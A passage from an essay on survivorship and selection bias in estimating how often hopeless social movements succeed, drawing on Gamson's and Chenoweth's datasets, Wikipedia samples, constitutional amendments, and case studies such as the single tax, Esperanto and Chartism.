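The number of victories becomes informative once the listener knows the number of attempts. Say that a speaker can name ten lost causes that won. If she had 200 to choose from, ten is a surprising total for the pessimist with a 1 percent rate, who expects two and would see ten or more about once in 25,000 tries. If she had 1,000 to choose from, the pessimist expects ten. The audience hears the same list in both cases. (The calculation also assumes that the victories are independent. Several communist governments fell within weeks of one another in 1989, and they should not count as that many separate draws.)

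Business writers commonly leave out the number of attempts. *Good, great, or lucky?* (2010), a statistical study of which companies outperform by more than chance would allow, looked at a handful of well-known books about corporate success. It reported that none of them seriously tried to check statistically whether its chosen companies had done anything special compared with a suitable reference population. With enough companies in the market, some will do very well for a decade by luck.

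Finding no victories would also be informative. If the speaker searched all 200 causes and admitted that none had won, the optimist's 20 percent rate would be practically ruled out, because that result almost never happens at 20 percent but happens 13 percent of the time at 1 percent. Finding at least one victory was very likely at either rate, which is why the ratio of 1.15 is so weak.

An example is most informative when someone picks it before knowing how it ends. Suppose that in 2000 the listener had written down five causes that experts considered hopeless, and that by 2015 exactly one of them had won. Even with four defeats, that result is about 8.5 times as probable under a 20 percent success rate as under a 1 percent rate. If she had started with even odds between the two rates, she would now be almost 90 percent confident in the higher one. These five causes would teach her far more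 about the odds than the best story out of 200. McAdam and Boudet took a similar approach in choosing their 20 communities. Elmore's memory of 2000 is different, because she picked gay marriage as her example after it had won.

### What late winners have in common

Even an accurate success rate for lost causes in general would not establish that persistence wins.

Suppose 1,000 movements have each campaigned for ten years without success. Of these, 400 carry on for decades, and 20 of them win. The other 600 give up. Other people may later take up an abandoned demand, as happened with most of what the Chartists wanted. Some of the 600 abandoned demands will therefore also become law, and the invented scenarios below differ only in how many do.

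| | Persisted (400): demand granted | Gave up (600): demand granted | Share of all granted demands whose supporters persisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence helps | 20 (5%) | 6 (1%) | 77% |
| Persistence makes no difference | 20 (5%) | 30 (5%) | 40% |
| Persistence hurts | 20 (5%) | 60 (10%) | 25% |

(Persistence might hurt if a discredited organisation clings to a demand and keeps more acceptable people away from it.)

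A historian who writes a book about movements that won after decades of struggle will write the same book in all three worlds. It will have 20 chapters, and every movement in it will have persisted, because a movement that stops campaigning in its eleventh year cannot win in its fortieth. The 380 movements that campaigned for decades and lost persisted too. Among movements of this age, persistence is equally common in winners and losers, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not help distinguish them.

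Jerker Denrell, an organisation theorist and one of the three scholars behind the example of able and less able people, gives his students a sillier version, that all successful executives brush their teeth (Krakovsky, 2004). Persistence is admittedly more relevant to winning than toothbrushing is, since a movement cannot win late unless it still exists, just as nobody can win a lottery without a ticket. But that does not show whether persistence is worth decades of work, which is what the 380 put in.

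Studying winners alone can sometimes reveal whether a trait helps. Lifchits and colleagues use Bayes' theorem to show that if a trait is more common in a representative sample of successes than in the whole population, success is more probable with the trait than without it. In the table, 40 percent of all the movements persisted. In the top row, 77 percent of the granted demands had persistent supporters, so persistence is associated with success. That share is 40 percent in the middle row and below 40 percent in the bottom row.

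To use the test, a historian must count every granted demand, including those whose first supporters had long since given up, and know how common persistence was among all 1,000 causes. The historian with 20 chapters has neither figure. Her sample shows persistence at 100 percent only because she chose movements that had struggled for decades. Lifchits and colleagues call this selection on the independent variable, where an author picks cases for the trait she wants to credit, and note that it usually accompanies selection on success. A list of great victories that leaves out quick ones, such as Pauline Sabin's over Prohibition, has this problem.

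In *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions*, Denrell and Kovács (2015) used simulations and the text archive of the *New York Times* to show that estimates of what makes a practice popular are biased if researchers study only practices that were once popular.

Even the complete table would not prove that persistence causes victory. Supporters are more likely to stay with a movement that seems to be making progress. If promising movements both persist and win more often, the table will show persistent movements winning more often even if persistence contributed nothing. Testing whether persistence helps requires comparing movements whose prospects looked similar when some of them gave up.

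### Risky practices among the survivors

Denrell's *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) is the best-known account of how studying survivors misleads people about methods. Managers learn from the organisations around them, but many that failed have disappeared through bankruptcy, and books and the business press concentrate on those that did well. Denrell showed that a risky practice can then appear to improve performance even if it is unrelated to performance across all organisations, including those that failed.

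Suppose that 500 firms adopt a risky practice and 500 a cautious one. Half of the risky firms gain 10 million dollars and half lose 10 million, while every cautious firm breaks even, so the average result is zero for both practices. Suppose also that a loss of 10 million puts a firm out of business. An observer who arrives afterwards finds 250 risky firms, each 10 million dollars richer, and 500 cautious firms that broke even. She concludes that the risky practice is more profitable, although half the firms that adopted it went out of business.

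According to Denrell, the practices that look better than they are include unreliable ones, poorly informed ones, and those that stake an organisation's resources on one thing. A political movement that refuses every compromise makes a similar bet. If it wins, it may win everything, but if it loses, it is likely to collapse and drop out of the record. A movement that settles for small gains does neither. People who look at surviving and celebrated movements would then see a link between refusing to compromise and great victories, even if compromise did just as well on average. Denrell wrote about firms, so this is an analogy, but the argument applies wherever a practice leads to widely varying outcomes and the worst outcomes go unseen.

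Krakovsky reports that Denrell got the idea in a seminar about people who had founded several companies. The presenter praised them for persisting after early failures and for winning support when most people were sceptical. Denrell thought that a person also needs these traits "in order to fail spectacularly". Someone who abandons a bad project early loses little money, while someone who persists and keeps winning support can lose far more. He adds that people call the same conduct visionary if it worked and reckless if it did not. They seem to choose between "persistent" and "stubborn" in the same way.

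Outlasting rivals for more rounds does not prove greater skill. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens describe a simple model in which an agent's performance each period is skill plus random noise. In the model, the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall as selection continues.

### Spectacular victories

People looking for encouragement tend to pick the most spectacular victories, and there is a separate reason to be careful about learning from those. In 2012 Denrell and Chengwei Liu published *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the paper's models. In one, agents go through a series of trials. Most have roughly average skill, and a few are exceptional. Success in one trial raises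 an agent's chances in the next, and failure lowers them.

When this feedback is weak, the agents with the most successes are also the most skilled on average, but when it is strong, they are less skilled on average than those somewhat below them. Agents of middling skill far outnumber exceptional ones, and a few of them reach the top because the feedback multiplies an early run of luck. Luck can't add much to the record of an exceptional agent, which is already excellent. Denrell and Liu obtained a similar result from a model with random noise and no feedback, and concluded that people should not automatically imitate the highest performers.

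Some data fit this pattern. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that had reached the top 20 fell to between 40 and 45, on average, with their next single. The acts with the best predicted follow-up had peaked between 22 and 30. The pattern is milder among Swedish men whose scores on a compulsory military test were matched to their later earnings. Their average scores rise with pay up to about 60,000 euros a year, then level off and dip slightly among the highest earners.

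One political victory can also make the next more likely. In the autumn of 1989, each time a communist government gave way without Soviet troops intervening, it became safer to demonstrate in the next country. The speed of Czechoslovakia's revolution is therefore weak evidence that its dissidents' methods were good, although they may well have been. A movement that won something modest without such help from events abroad might be a better model, but it is less likely to be commemorated.

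*Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) reports 2,301 simulation runs in which artificial scientists could borrow pieces of one another's theories. Communities that preferred the theories that seemed most successful eliminated poor explanations efficiently, but they explored fewer possibilities and failed to find better ones. The gap between how good their theories looked to them and how good they were also grew. Activists who all study the same three or four victories could plausibly narrow their tactics in the same way, though the simulation did not model political campaigns.

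### When coming from behind is impressive

Denrell's later work suggests that persistence deserves some credit after all. In *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, he and his colleagues ask when someone who succeeds after an early failure deserves more credit than someone with a smoother record. They imagine equal numbers of strong and weak competitors. At first, the strong succeed 60 percent of the time and the weak 40 percent. Failure uses up resources, so after failing, the strong succeed half the time and the weak only a fifth of the time. A competitor who fails and then succeeds has a 62.5 percent chance of being strong, compared with 53 percent for one who succeeds and then fails.

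The result depends on how much failure lowers the weak's chances of later success. If the weak succeed 30 percent of the time after a failure, both figures are 53 percent and the comeback deserves no extra credit. Denrell and colleagues found patterns that fit their model among Canadian hockey players. Those who reached the National Hockey League without being chosen for the junior league scored more points and earned higher salaries than those who had been chosen.

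Admirers of the abolitionists may be right that a movement that wins after years of defeat was probably unusually strong. But that judgment applies to movements that have already come back. In the same example, a competitor who has failed once and not yet tried again has only a 40 percent chance of being strong and about a one in three chance of succeeding next time.

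## How often movements win when the failures are counted

The success rates in the earlier tables were invented to keep the arithmetic simple. A few scholars, and at least two hobbyists, have measured real ones by starting from a list that includes failures and checking how many won. Their results range from less than a quarter of 1 percent to 51 percent because they counted different things, so each figure is hard to interpret without knowing the rules used to count it.

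### A random sample of American groups

In the 1970s the sociologist William Gamson studied how protest groups in the United States usually fare. According to Fuller (2005), in *What Works?*, a review of research on nonviolent action, he randomly selected 53 groups from the hundreds that had existed between 1800 and 1945. A group did not have to be famous or successful to be included, although somebody must have left a record of it.

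Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, explains that Gamson judged each group by whether its opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman for some set of interests, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages during the campaign or its aftermath. In his terms, a group could get both (full response), neither (collapse), new advantages without acceptance (preemption), or acceptance without new advantages (co-optation).

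Fuller reports that 26 of the 53 groups (49 percent) won most or all of the advantages they wanted. That is far higher than the 7.5 percent in the invented world of 1,000 causes, and a campaigner could reasonably find it encouraging.

Critics whom Giugni cites objected, however, that trade unions made up a large part of the sample. A union seeking higher wages may face a hard fight, but informed people would not usually have called its cause hopeless. Another critic, Morris Zelditch, doubted that the 53 cases were independent, since one group's success may depend on what happens to others in the sample. If a new law strengthens every union at once, several victories are really one event, much like the governments that fell within weeks of one another in 1989.

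The list Gamson drew from was probably also incomplete. Amenta and his colleagues found 1,247 national organisations for the twentieth century alone, while Gamson had only hundreds of groups for a period almost 50% longer. The definitions differ, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable. But groups that left no trace are missing from both lists, and they probably lost more often than the groups that were recorded.

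Success rates also varied greatly with a group's goal. Groups that wanted to displace their opponents did much worse than those that only wanted something from them. Fuller's examples of failure are revolutionary groups that hoped to replace the American government and early labour organisations that wanted workers to take over companies and run them. Labour organisations that asked employers for concessions had some success.

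This result has held up better than most of Gamson's others. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, analysed his data with more elaborate statistics and found that groups threatening to replace or destroy established groups were usually unsuccessful. According to Giugni, not having this aim was the strongest predictor of success in their analysis, ahead of having many allies, avoiding internal splits, pursuing specific and limited goals, and being willing to use sanctions. R. Scott Frey and two colleagues confirmed the finding in 1992 using three versions of the data: Gamson's original, one with changes a critic had proposed, and one with their own changes. They used three because scholars disagreed about how to treat some of the 53 records.

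Jack Goldstone concluded in 1980 that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on whether or when it succeeded. He thought broad national crises were decisive. If he was right, persistence helps somewhat, because a group that lasts longer is more likely to be there when a crisis comes. But the group can do little to bring the crisis closer, and one that gives up in its eleventh year may lose nothing if the next crisis is 40 years away. Gamson and others disputed this reading at length, and Frey and his colleagues suggested a model that includes both strategy and circumstances.

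### Campaigns to bring down a government

Campaigns to remove a government aim to displace their opponent, so Gamson's findings suggest that nearly all of them fail. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) reports a much higher success rate.

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth counts 628 maximalist campaigns between 1900 and 2019. These are mass campaigns to remove a national leadership or to win territorial independence, whether by secession or by expelling an occupier or colonial power. In 325 of them people relied overwhelmingly on nonviolent methods such as strikes and demonstrations, and the other 303 involved organised armed resistance. By the end of the period 565 had finished, which leaves 63 unresolved cases. The results for the finished ones were:

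| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

A campaign counts as a success if the government fell, or the territory became independent, because of the campaign and within a year of its peak. The time limit keeps researchers from crediting a campaign with something that happened long after it faded, but it also makes the result depend on where they place the peak. Solidarity had about ten million members in 1981 but came to power only in 1989. Chenoweth lists communist Poland among the regimes that fell to nonviolent movements, which fits the rule only if the campaign peaked in the late 1980s, not in 1981. Coders could record a long campaign with several surges as one success or as two failures and a success, which would make it harder to use the data to test whether persistence helps.

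The restriction to mass campaigns is the more important filter. Average peak participation in a nonviolent campaign was about 2 percent of the country's population in the 1980s, 2.7 percent in the 1990s and 1.3 percent after 2010. Even 1.3 percent of a country of 50 million is 650,000 people. A movement that large has already overcome most of the obstacles that keep causes from making progress, including the difficulty of forming at all. In 19 of the 20 communities that McAdam and Boudet studied, no opposition movement formed.

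This probably explains much of the conflict with Gamson. His groups did not need a mass following to be included, and most American revolutionaries never came close to one. They also faced a stable republic, while many of Chenoweth's campaigns faced colonial empires and dictatorships. Chenoweth argues that nonviolent campaigns do not win mainly against weak or restrained governments, and that their advantage over violent campaigns remains after allowing for regime type, repression and military strength. But that argument compares kinds of mass campaign, and doesn't show how likely a small group of would-be revolutionaries is to become a mass campaign.

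Suppose that one in 50 attempts to bring down a government grows into a mass campaign, that half of the mass campaigns win, and that no attempt wins without becoming one. Then about 1 percent of attempts win. Chenoweth's 51 percent applies to an organiser who already has half a million people in the streets, while the rate for all attempts is more relevant to one who has only a mailing list. That rate may not be 1 percent, since the one in 50 is a guess and nobody seems to have counted the attempts that stayed small.

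From the 1960s until about 2010, more than 40 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, and in the 1990s 65 percent did. Since 2010, fewer than 34 percent have succeeded, compared with 8 percent of violent campaigns. Someone whose idea of revolution comes from 1989 and the years just after it is therefore thinking of the most favourable period in the record.

Chenoweth attributes the decline mainly to changes in the campaigns, which have become smaller and rely too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes and other mass noncooperation. This is plausible, but better records could also explain part of the decline. People launched 96 nonviolent maximalist campaigns between 2010 and 2019, up from 60 in the previous decade, and Chenoweth suggests that one reason for the growth is that the internet has made it easier to learn about events that used to go unreported.

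If so, the older decades are missing some campaigns, and most of the missing ones must have failed, because the world notices when protesters overthrow a government. For example, if researchers know of 40 campaigns from an earlier decade and 26 of them won, the recorded success rate is 65 percent. If another 20 failed without any foreign reporter noticing, the true rate was 43 percent. Finding more of the small failures would also lower the average size of the recorded campaigns, so the drop in participation doesn't settle which explanation is right, and both may be.

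The 2010s figures are also incomplete because many of the campaigns had not finished. At the end of 2019, 24 nonviolent campaigns from earlier years were still going, in addition to the 15 that had begun that year. A decade's success rate can rise or fall as its unresolved cases end, depending on whether quick or slow campaigns are more likely to win.

### Two random samples from Wikipedia

Chenoweth's method leaves out abolition, votes for women, gay marriage and every other cause that sought a new law rather than a new government. There is a rough exercise that covers such causes. In January 2019 a user of the discussion forum LessWrong offered $100 to anyone who would take a random quarter of the 110 social movements on a Wikipedia list, about 28, and judge whether they had succeeded.

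One volunteer scored 28 movements from −1, for a cause that had clearly failed and that history had repudiated, to 3, for total or near-total victory. The scores came out like this:

| Score | Meaning | Movements |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Total or near-total victory | 1 |
| 2 | Major, lasting cultural force | 8 |
| 1 | Partial success | 8 |
| 0 | No clear lasting success | 9 |
| −1 | Clear failure | 2 |

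The campaign for women's suffrage received the only 3. The zeros included an attempt to rebrand atheists as "Brights", a farmers' protest movement in Weimar Germany, and Occupy.

A second volunteer, nunosempere (2019), drew another sample and asked, among other questions, whether each movement had produced the change it said it wanted. The answer was clearly yes for 16 percent, ambiguous or a minor victory for 40 percent, and no for 44 percent, which fits counts of 4, 10 and 11 in a list of 25 movements. The volunteer had excluded two entries, one a duplicate and the other too broad to judge.

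With samples this small, the gap between one success in 28 and four in 25 could be due to chance. nunosempere also judged the movements quickly, relying on their Wikipedia pages and admitting to falling back on gut feeling, but recorded a score for personal sympathy with each movement so that readers could look for bias. nunosempere suggests that a better method would be to write down each movement's three main objectives and judge them separately.

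The user who offered the money conceded that the list would be "biased towards somewhat successful movements", though he had not heard of at least half of them. A movement gets onto the list only if someone cares enough to write its article and someone else adds it. Even among the listed movements, each volunteer judged that fewer than one in five clearly got what it wanted.

nunosempere also asked whether each movement had succeeded as a community, and here 48 percent were clear successes, three times the share that had changed the world as they intended. A movement can evidently keep its members, meetings and sense of purpose for a long time without winning. Somebody who meets a lively, long-established movement and infers that its persistence is paying off may be confusing these two kinds of success.

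The scores also depend on when the volunteers gave them. The first volunteer put the temperance movement among the two clear failures, because Americans had repealed Prohibition and now mostly deride it. In 1920 it would have earned a 3. The sample also included both sides of the American abortion dispute, each with a 2. Three years later the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling that had made abortion a constitutional right, and a volunteer repeating the exercise today would probably give the two sides different scores. Opponents like these cannot both win completely, so a list with many such pairs can't have a very high rate of total victory.

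### Eleven thousand proposals and 27 amendments

Attempts to amend the United States Constitution are a narrow kind of change, but the record of them is nearly complete because every proposal by a member of Congress goes into the official record, however little chance it has. Members have introduced more than 11,000 since 1789. Congress has approved 33 by the required two-thirds vote in each house and sent them to the states, which have ratified 27.

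Less than a quarter of 1 percent of the proposed amendments became part of the Constitution, but 82 percent of the 33 that Congress passed did. Most of the failed proposals now interest only archivists. Someone who knew only about the amendments that states had voted on would overestimate the success rate by a factor of more than 300.

The 11,000 proposals overstate the number of failed causes, because members of Congress keep reintroducing the same ideas. Senator Aaron Sargent proposed the women's suffrage amendment in 1878. The Senate voted it down in 1887, and supporters kept reintroducing it until Congress approved it in 1919 and the states ratified it in 1920. A count of proposals records suffrage as one success and many failures, although it was a single cause that succeeded.

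A cause can also mostly win after its amendment fails. In 1924 Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have let it regulate child labour, but too few states ratified it. In 1938 Congress restricted child labour by ordinary legislation, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1941. Someone counting amendments would record a defeat, though few of the campaigners would have agreed.

The Twenty-seventh Amendment shows that a demand can succeed without persistent campaigning. In 1789 Congress sent the states a rule that a change in its members' pay could not take effect until after the next election. Not enough states ratified it, and hardly anyone campaigned for it for most of the next two centuries. In 1982 Gregory Watson, a student in Texas, found the proposal, argued that it was still pending, and began writing to state legislatures. It became part of the Constitution in 1992.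 The original supporters were long dead, and their demand succeeded because someone new took it up. Similarly, in some of the invented scenarios, some demands of the 600 movements that gave up were still granted.

### Why the rates are so far apart

Side by side, the counts look like this:

| Count | How a case got in | What counted as winning | Share that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamson's American groups, 1800–1945 | Existed and left a record | Most or all of the new advantages sought | 49% |
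| Chenoweth's finished campaigns, 1900–2019 | Grew into a mass campaign against a government or for independence | Overthrow or independence within a year of the peak | 51% nonviolent, 26% violent |
| Wikipedia list, first volunteer | Somebody put it on the list | Total or near-total victory | 4% |
| Wikipedia list, nunosempere | Somebody put it on the list | Clearly produced the change it said it wanted | 16% |
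| Constitutional amendments since 1789 | One member of Congress proposed it | Ratification | under 0.25% |

The harder it is to get onto a list, the more often the causes on it tend to win, since many of the things that get a cause listed (members, money, allies in office) also help it succeed. One willing politician can propose an amendment, while a maximalist campaign takes hundreds of thousands of people who risk arrest or worse.

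Published research on movements also covers a highly selected set of cases. In *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) reviewed 45 articles published in leading sociology journals since 2001 and found 54 analyses of whether a movement had influenced politics. All but four reported at least one positive effect. In 38 of the 54, or 70 percent, the influence was moderate or strong.

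As McAdam complained, though, scholars mostly study large movements. Thirty-one of the 54 analyses dealt with five of the six movements that the *New York Times* had covered most in the twentieth century, and the black civil rights and feminist movements alone accounted for 22. For the three most covered movements, only 3 of 24 analyses found weak influence or none. For the others, 13 of 30 found weak, absent or harmful influence. The less successful movements appear in only a handful of articles in these journals, and most of the small ones do not appear at all. Amenta and colleagues conclude that the research has established that the largest movements had some political impact, but has not settled whether most movements matter.

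Influence is also a lower bar than victory. A movement that moves a few votes in a legislature has influence, even if the bill fails. Gamson's "most or all" of the advantages sought is stricter, and stricter again is the first Wikipedia volunteer's total or near-total victory. Had that volunteer drawn the line at a score of 1, the success rate would have been 17 in 28, or 61 percent, and at a score of 2 it would have been 9 in 28, or 32 percent. The same person rating the same movements can therefore report 4, 32 or 61 percent. (Which of these best deserves the name of winning is a dispute that some causes make much harder than others.)

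The unit of counting affects the success rate nearly as much. Suppose a cause has five organisations working for it, and its friends in Congress propose the same amendment 20 times over 40 years, succeeding on the last attempt. Someone counting organisations, as Gamson did, would record five victories in five. Someone counting proposals would record one in 20, and someone counting causes one in one. If the amendment never passed, all three would record only failures. A popular cause that wins therefore adds several victories to a count like Gamson's, but only one to a count of proposals, where it barely changes the rate.

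Because the five rates come from samples with different entry rules, they don't contradict one another, and averaging them would be a mistake. A person who wants a base rate for her own cause needs to know which entry rule it already satisfies. Chenoweth's list is the wrong source for a cause that has an organisation but not a mass following. The 49 percent from Gamson's sample is too high for a cause that aims to force a powerful opponent out of business, because the sample includes unions that only wanted a better contract.

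### Nobody wrote down the odds beforehand

Even the right list would not show how often lost causes win, because none of these counts records what informed people at the time thought of each group's chances. The 49 percent covers both American groups that looked hopeless and those that did not.

The overall success rate only loosely limits the rate for groups that looked hopeless. Gamson found 26 winners among his 53 groups. Suppose 30 of the 53 had looked hopeless at the start and 23 had looked promising. If every promising group won, only three of the hopeless ones did, or 10 percent. If all 26 winners came from the hopeless groups, 87 percent of those groups won. The second case is absurd, since every promising group would have lost, but the total doesn't rule it out. The true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 87 percent, and only a record of opinions from the time would narrow that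 range.

Researchers have identified things that make victory harder, such as trying to displace an opponent, and these could serve as a rough substitute. The 2010 review by Amenta and colleagues lists others: policies tied to a country's deepest political divisions, policies with a lot of money or power at stake, military matters, and questions on which the public already holds strong views. Movements seem to have little influence in these areas, partly because powerful people oppose them. Several studies found that protests against the Vietnam War, and later against military spending, achieved little or nothing.

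However, how difficult an issue is differs from how hopeless people think it is. Elmore's argument concerns changes that experts thought nearly impossible but that happened anyway. Finding out how often experts are wrong in this way requires comparing their opinions with the results. Data on an issue's difficulty can show only how often movements overcome a given obstacle.

Asking people afterwards doesn't help much either, because they know how it turned out. Chenoweth observes that many regimes look immovable until a nonviolent movement topples them, "after which observers claim that the regimes were weak after all." A researcher who used history books to rate the prospects of old campaigns would be relying on writers who also knew the outcome. Their accounts could lead her to rate those prospects too high or too low, for the reasons Elmore and Goldman give.

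No dataset of movements appears to avoid this problem, but building one would not be especially difficult. A researcher would start from a list compiled without regard to outcomes, find dated opinions about each cause from its early years, and only then look up what happened. Gamson published his complete data, so his 53 groups would be a natural place to begin. Different people should judge the early prospects and the final outcome, so that neither judgement affects the other.

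The sample would have to be larger than his, but not enormous. Suppose a researcher found 100 causes that informed people had written off. If 1 percent of such causes succeed, she would find three or more winners about 8 percent of the time. If 5 percent succeed, she would find that many about 88 percent of the time. Learning only that at least three of the 100 had won would therefore favour the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of about 11. She would learn more from the exact number, since exactly three winners give a ratio of only about 2.3 and exactly five give about 62.

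Opinions about a cause's chances are easier to find for recent causes, because forecasting contests have been collecting dated probabilities on political questions for years. For older causes, the researcher would depend on newspapers, letters, and the speeches of opponents, who had their own reasons to call a cause hopeless. Many causes would have no opinions on record. Nearly a quarter of the organisations on Amenta's list, for example, never appeared in the *New York Times*. Leaving such causes out would bring back survivorship bias, since a cause that informed people never bothered to dismiss was probably in a worse position than one they called impossible.

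## Persistent causes that lost, and causes whose outcome is disputed

Counts like Gamson's and Chenoweth's show how many movements failed but not what decades of failure look like. Five hand-picked failures are no better as a sample than a list of winners, but they can refute the idea that persistence is enough to win. They are better documented than most defeated causes, so the typical persistent cause that failed probably made less progress than any of them.

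### The single tax

Henry George, a printer and journalist from California, published *Progress and Poverty* in 1879. He argued that land becomes valuable because a community grows up around it, so a landowner who collects rent takes value that other people created. He wanted the government to tax away the rent of bare land and abolish all other taxes, a policy his followers called the single tax. Young (1916), in *The Single Tax Movement in the United States*, reports that publishers had printed more than two million copies of *Progress and Poverty* by 1905.

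In 1886 New York's trade unions put George up for mayor. He finished second with 68,110 votes, or 31 percent, ahead of Theodore Roosevelt. According to Young, George and many of his followers now expected "immediate success", and people at a meeting after the election cheered him as the next governor and president. The single tax became a lost cause only over the following years, as the unions and socialists who had backed George drifted away. He died in 1897, days before the vote in his second campaign for mayor.

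George's followers campaigned for another 40 years. In 1909 the soap manufacturer Joseph Fels endowed a fund to bring in the tax somewhere in the United States within five years. The Robert Schalkenbach Foundation, which promotes George's ideas, counts Newton Baker, Woodrow Wilson's secretary of war, among the movement's allies.

Voters were less supportive. Between 1912 and 1915 the single taxers' proposals, most of them modest ones to lighten the tax on buildings, won 29.5 percent of the votes cast. In *The Single Tax Amendment* (1916), the economist Carl Plehn, an opponent of the single tax, counted 23 American votes on such measures, of which only three passed. Two years later, Oregon repealed one of the three. Young also describes setbacks in cities. The state tax commission ruled against a measure in Everett, Washington, and voters in Pueblo, Colorado, repealed theirs before it had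 taken full effect.

A stricter version of the tax got 31 percent of the vote in California in 1916, the same share George had won in New York 30 years earlier. A 1938 proposal there got 17 percent. *California Single-Tax Campaigns (1916-1930s)*, a Georgist reference page, treats it as the last major attempt of its kind in the country.

A 31 percent vote also overstated the number of believers. In 1916 the editor of the movement's main journal guessed that the United States had between 25,000 and 50,000 convinced single taxers, and Young doubted that the number had grown much since George's death. The movement did leave a few traces. Arden, a village that single taxers founded in Delaware in 1900, still pays its taxes largely out of land rents, according to *Single Tax Movement*, in the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia. Pittsburgh taxed buildings more lightly than land until 2001. Many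 economists still think taxing land is a good idea.

### Esperanto

Ludwik Zamenhof, a Warsaw eye doctor, proposed an easy, neutral second language in 1887 under the name Dr Esperanto, meaning "one who hopes". In the English edition, *Dr. Esperanto's International Language*, he predicted that readers would pick up the book with "an incredulous smile". So he knew that informed people would think the idea hopeless, and had thought about why.

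Zamenhof believed that nearly everyone would welcome a common language but would each wait for the others to learn it. He therefore asked readers to sign a promise to learn his language once ten million people had publicly made the same promise. Signing took almost no effort and removed the risk of learning a language that nobody else spoke. He received about a thousand responses. Europeana's *How Esperanto started and developed* describes a directory from 1889 with the names and addresses of more than a thousand Esperantists.

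Zamenhof was scathing about Volapük, a rival invented language that was more popular at the time. He wrote that its following would reach a certain number and stop growing, because an indifferent world would not bother to learn a language to speak with a few people. Volapük did collapse within a few years. His forecast also fits his own language, Esperanto, rather well, although Esperanto has outlived Volapük by more than a century and survived persecution under Hitler and Stalin.

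Estimates of the number of Esperanto speakers today run from 150,000 to two million or more. Fiedler and Brosch (2022), in *Main current domains*, consider 500,000 reasonable and think that far fewer are fluent. Even 500,000 is a twentieth of the number Zamenhof asked for. His followers have an extensive literature and an association with members in more than 120 countries, but Fiedler and Brosch find that people hardly use the language in trade and that no state administration has adopted it. English has become something like the world's common second language instead. Esperanto may be the clearest example of the difference nunosempere found between movements that succeed as communities and movements that change the world as they intended.

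### Vivisection, world government and the reform of Spain

The Irish writer Frances Power Cobbe founded a society in London in 1875 to protect animals from vivisection, the cutting open of live animals for research. Queen Victoria sympathised, and Cobbe's supporters included Lord Shaftesbury, Cardinal Manning and the poets Tennyson and Browning. In 1876 Parliament required experimenters to hold a licence. Cobbe thought the law far too weak, and two years later her society began to demand a total ban. Many members compared their campaign to the one against slavery and expected it to end similarly. The society probably never had more than several thousand members. It split in 1898 over whether to accept lesser reforms, and Cobbe left to found a stricter one.

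Licensed animal experiments in Britain rose from a few hundred a year in the late 1870s to tens of thousands a year before the First World War, as medical research began to produce treatments such as the antitoxin for diphtheria. Both societies still exist under other names, but British laboratories now carry out more than two million procedures a year.

World federalists wanted nations to hand over their armies, or at least their nuclear weapons, to a world government. A few activists were campaigning for one in 1937, but the movement grew only after Hiroshima, when many people thought the alternative was another world war within a few years. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, had nearly 50,000 American members by 1949. That year more than 100 members of the House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution to make world federation a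 goal of American foreign policy. The Korean War and the hunt for communists at home then made the idea look naive or disloyal, and most members left. The world war they feared has not happened, which must also have made recruiting harder. A small organisation continues, and it helped coordinate the groups that pressed for an International Criminal Court.

The reformers of the Spanish Enlightenment had official support for much longer. From the 1760s they founded "societies of friends of the country" in about 70 towns to improve farming, industry and schools, and Charles III, who reigned until 1788, appointed several of them to high office. They expected a well-advised king to reform Spain from above. Their best-known document was a careful 1795 report by Gaspar Melchor de Jovellanos on the problems of Spanish agriculture. It was widely read, but the government did nothing about it. When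 Napoleon invaded in 1808, some reformers took posts under the French while others, including Jovellanos, joined the resistance. Most Spaniards came to associate the reformers' ideas with the invader. In 1814 Ferdinand VII restored absolute rule and drove many reformers into exile.

The Spanish reformers may not belong among the causes that lost. Spain abolished the Inquisition for good in 1834 and soon began selling off church lands, which was close to part of what Jovellanos had recommended. The movement looked like a failure in 1814, but by 1850 its outcome was less clear.

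### Chartism

British Chartists set out six demands in the People's Charter of 1838. At its height, Chartism was much larger than the other five movements. It claimed more than three million signatures for its 1842 petition, far more people than could then vote. The movement dwindled after its last petition failed in 1848, and it held its final national convention in 1858, but five of its six demands later became law.

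| Demand | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| No property qualification for members of parliament | Abolished the qualification in 1858 |
| Secret ballot | Introduced it in 1872 |
| Constituencies of equal size | Went most of the way in 1885 |
| Pay for members of parliament | Began paying them in 1911 |
| Votes for all men | Gave men the vote at 21 in 1918 |
| A general election every year | Never agreed |

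Chartism counts as a failure if the case is defined as an organisation, and as close to a triumph if it is defined as a set of demands. Chenoweth's one-year rule would also make it a failure. A man who signed the first petition at 25 would have been over 100 by the time all men could vote.

The Chartists, whom campaigners sometimes cite as proof that persistence eventually succeeds, had stopped campaigning as a national movement before Parliament granted four of the five demands. Their cause therefore resembles the abandoned causes in the earlier invented table whose demands became law anyway. Former Chartists joined later campaigns for the vote, and the memory of the great petitions may have made ministers more willing to give way, but party rivalry and the First World War also contributed a lot. The dates in the table don't show what caused the reforms, so they can't settle how much credit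 the Chartists deserve.

### Winning and then losing

American temperance campaigners had the opposite experience. They organised nationally from 1826, won bans on alcohol in about a dozen states in the 1850s, lost most of them, and started again. By January 1919 enough states had ratified the Eighteenth Amendment to ban the sale of alcohol nationwide, and 46 of the 48 states eventually ratified it. Although constitutional amendments were supposed to be permanent, this one was repealed less than 14 years after it took effect (see the account of Pauline Sabin's organisation).

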